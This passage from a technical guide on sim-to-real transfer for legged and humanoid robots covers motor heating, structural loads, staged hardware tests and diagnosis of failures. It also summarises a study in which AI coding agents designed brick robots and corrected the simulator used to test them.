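If the joint can sustain 25 N m, the motor will eventually overheat during this movement, even though the plain average torque is only 20 N m.

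Structural failure gives less warning. While Fey and colleagues developed their throwing and lifting policies, links 2 and 4 of the robot's arm failed and link 5 bent slightly. The fast movements had stressed the material beyond its yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. In the original arm, only the motors carried the load from link to link, and each motor was supported on only one side. The team added supports and bearings at the joints of links 2 to 5, made link 2 from square aluminium tube, and updated the masses in the robot file.

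A real motor can't exceed its torque limit, so these links failed under movements the motors could produce. Correct torque limits in the simulator would not have prevented the failures. Joint torque also leaves out much of the load on a link. For example, a 2 kg mass at the end of a 0.74 m arm turning at 10 rad/s pulls outwards along the arm with 148 N, more than seven times its weight, and this pull adds nothing to the torque the motor must supply.

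To check for this before a hardware test, the engineer can log the full forces and bending loads at each joint in simulation and compare them with the manufacturer's ratings. Fey and colleagues leave adding structural limits to training for future work. Until training includes those limits, the engineer needs to inspect the arm for cracks and looseness after each increase in the demands on it.

### First runs on the robot

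The first runs should limit the damage from a mistake. In *SLIM* (2025), tests of a four-legged robot with an arm began with separate policies for the arm on a table and for the legs without the arm. The complete robot stayed on a leash until its policy was reliable. One button ended a run, and the robot stopped by itself if its computer froze or the connection dropped. A humanoid should have an overhead tether that catches falls but carries no weight during normal walking, since any support reduces the torque the legs need.

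*StyleLoco* (2025) adds a controller that monitors joint positions, speeds and torques and smoothly reduces commands near the limits. Such a controller protects the robot but can make a bad policy look acceptable, so testers should log every intervention.

At low speed, the tester compares the torque that the controller commands with the torque the joint delivers. The pattern of any mismatch points to its cause:

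- A shortfall that grows with speed suggests a wrong torque-speed limit or low voltage.
- A nearly constant shortfall that reverses with the direction of motion suggests friction.
- The right torque at the wrong time suggests delay.

The torque that a robot logs as delivered is often an estimate. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its torque values came from the motor controller, not from sensors. The lower-leg joint had a linkage between motor and leg, so the team had to divide its values by the linkage ratio before comparing them with those from the other joints. Without a torque sensor, the tester can start the simulator from a recorded state, replay the next tenth of a second of commands, and compare the simulated joint speeds with the real ones.

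Speed should also be measured independently of the robot's commands and its own estimates. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) entered a Unitree G1 in running races. Over 1,500 m, the commanded speed was 4.0 m/s, the robot's own estimate averaged 2.98 m/s, and the average speed calculated from the official time was 3.23 m/s.

### Raising the demands in steps

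Once the torques match at low speed, the tester raises one demand at a time, such as speed, load or jump height. Fey and colleagues had their robot lift a 5-pound dumbbell before trying 10 pounds. In the sled task, the robot pulled a cart against 113 N of friction for over 10 m, but when a heavier cart required 230 N, the robot moved it only about half a metre. The limit for sustained pulling therefore lies between 113 N and 230 N, and increasing the load in smaller steps would locate it more closely.

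Disturbance tests should come after the policy can handle steady motion. Chen and colleagues hit the Booster T1 with a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m. They estimate the impulse at up to about 50 N s, which is the ball's full momentum after descending from that height. The robot stayed on its feet in the trials they show.

Ten successes in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a policy that succeeds only 74 per cent of the time would achieve this about once in 20 attempts. Simulation can reduce the number of hardware trials needed if the tester repeats some of the real trials in the simulator and uses the differences to correct the simulated results. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that this gives a similarly precise estimate of real performance with 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials. The correction applies only to the policy and conditions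 in those trials, so the tester must check it again after retraining.

Overheating may take much longer to appear than a fall. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree Go2 carry 5 kg at 1 m/s. With an ordinary learned policy, the robot overheated and shut down after 19 minutes. With their policy, it ran for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. In training, they rewarded the policy for lowering the temperature that the hottest motors would eventually reach at their present torque and speed. They used this predicted temperature because the actual temperature changes too slowly for reinforcement learning to connect it with individual movements.

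*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) reports a similar test with a 3 kg load, in which the ordinary policy stopped after seven minutes because one knee motor overheated. A ten-minute test would have revealed this failure but not the one on the Go2.

Running heats motors faster. The built-in protection on Inami and colleagues' G1 at first stopped the motors after about 50 m, and the robot fell. The team added heat-dissipation plates, a torque penalty in training, and a limiter that slows the robot when any motor's electronics pass 120 °C and stops it at 127 °C, just below the built-in cut-off of 130 °C. The temperature reached 120 °C after 22 seconds in the 100 m race, but took over seven and a half minutes to reach 119 °C in the slower 1,500 m race.

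### From symptom to cause

| Symptom on the robot | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Late or weak push-off | Less torque at high speed than in simulation, or unmodelled delay | Compare commanded and delivered torque just before take-off |
| Oscillation or buzzing at a joint | Delay, excessive controller stiffness, or too much simulated armature or damping | Measure the delay and re-run the simulation with it |
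| No response to small corrections | Static friction | Move the unloaded joint slowly back and forth |
| One motor shuts down on landing | Braking power or current above the drive's limit | Read the fault code and plot braking power |
| Several motors shut down together | Battery voltage dips under the combined load | Log voltage at the motors and the joints' total power |
| Overheating after minutes of normal motion | RMS torque above the continuous rating | Calculate RMS torque for each joint from the robot's log |
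| Good first runs, then weaker ones | Hot motors or a drained battery | Repeat with cool motors, then with a fresh battery |
| A joint becomes loose or a part bends | Structural load above the rating | Stop, inspect the part and calculate its load in simulation |

Adjusting the simulator until it reproduces a failure doesn't establish the cause, because most symptoms have more than one possible cause. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* describes an example on Digit, a humanoid that had trouble walking backwards. A search for simulator parameters that made the simulated robot fall could easily find changes with no plausible physical meaning. Policies retrained in the altered simulator failed in the same way as the original policy. Falls are also chaotic, so quite different motions can lead to falls that look alike.

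A proposed cause is more convincing if a separate measurement confirms it and the corrected simulator also predicts runs in which the robot did not fall. The tester should then repeat the simulation tests before returning to the hardware.

### RoboBuilder and the designs that failed on the real course

These tests matter partly because robots that pass in simulation often fail in reality. Nehme, Nam and colleagues (November 2026) measured how often a simulated pass holds up for small robots designed by AI in *RoboBuilder*. Four coding agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, designed machines from toy-style bricks, gears and motors, sometimes with 3D-printed parts, and wrote a motor program for each. Most of the machines had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a ramp, a rope or a seesaw, at one of three levels of difficulty. The team built the designs that passed in simulation and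 ran them on physical copies of the courses. They built 135 robots in an estimated 240 hours.

The first simulator used MuJoCo and took its values for friction, joint strength and motor torque from public part data and estimates. Fifteen of the first 22 designs passed in simulation, but none of the 15 crossed the real course in 44 tries. The real tyres gripped less than the simulator assumed, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears lifted out of mesh and loads shifted on slopes. A constant torque limit was not the problem, because the simulated motors already had torque limits that varied with speed.

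One of the agents, Claude Opus 5.5, then requested simple bench tests. The team hung beams from a joint and found that a friction pin holds a torque of 4.5 N mm, not the 24.5 N mm assumed in the simulation. The real pin can hold up a 10 g weight about 46 mm away, and the simulated pin could have held 54 g at the same distance. In another test, a brick began to slide on the course board at a slope of 23 degrees, which gives a friction coefficient of 0.42.

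The agent also compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs and added effects that the simulator had left out. Brick joints could now peel apart, badly supported gears could slip, and the battery voltage dropped under load. It kept a change only if the simulator reproduced the outcomes in one set of videos and still worked on a second set. The corrected simulator predicted nine of the ten outcomes in the second set, but the agent had used that set to choose its changes. New designs were a fairer test:

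| Simulator and level | Simulated passes built | Crossed the real course |
|---|---|---|
| Public part data, first designs | 15 | 0 (0%) |
| Corrected, level 1 | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| Corrected, level 2 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Corrected, level 3 | 19 | 8 (42%) |
| Corrected, all levels | 86 | 57 (66%) |
| Corrected, levels 1 and 2 | 67 | 49 (73%) |
| Levels 1 and 2 after redesign | 67 | 62 (93%) |

The improvement from 0 to 66 per cent is too large to be due to chance, although the designs differed before and after the correction. The percentages are a little high because each robot had up to three tries and needed only one success. At the two easier levels, 68 per cent of individual tries succeeded.

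For the last row, each agent watched videos of its failed robots and redesigned them. It could make a small change to its copy of the simulator if the change made the failed design fail in simulation too. A redesign also had to pass at least three of five simulations with random variations in motor speed and torque. In one case, spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation but spun against a ridge in reality. The agent lowered the friction of hard plastic on the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and its redesign crossed the real course.

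One round of this reduced the failures from 18 to 5. Nehme and colleagues think most of the gain came from redesigning after seeing the failure, but they did not test redesign and simulator correction separately. They also did not check each correction against other filmed runs, so some corrections may have reproduced a failure for the wrong reason, as happened with Digit. Since the redesigned robots faced the same obstacle again, the 93 per cent figure measures recovery from a known failure and can't be used to predict success on a new course.

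The simulator also underestimated some robots. Each agent designed one robot to attempt all ten level-1 obstacles, and two of these robots crossed six real obstacles after crossing only five in simulation. The team did not build the single-obstacle designs that failed in simulation, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

Several lessons also apply to learned policies. An assumed value can be wrong by a factor of five, and a cheap bench test can reveal the error. The best test of a simulator uses runs that were not used to fit it. The pass rate fell from 77 to 42 per cent as the obstacles got harder, so a simulator accurate enough for an easy task may not be accurate enough for a difficult one.

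The percentages themselves don't carry over to learned policies, because RoboBuilder's robots ran fixed, timed motor programs without sensors. If a wheel slipped, the program continued unchanged. A learned policy reads the joint angles and the body's tilt many times a second and can correct many such small errors, which should help it transfer. But training also tests far more variations than the 30 simulations an agent had for its first attempt at an obstacle, and a policy that responds to the robot's state can repeatedly exploit a favourable simulator error. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task.

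In RoboBuilder, an agent could replace a mechanism that had failed, and half of the 18 redesigns that the team built replaced at least a third of the parts. Someone training a policy for an existing robot usually has to keep the hardware, so they would instead correct the simulator and retrain the policy. RoboBuilder did not test how much performance this would recover.
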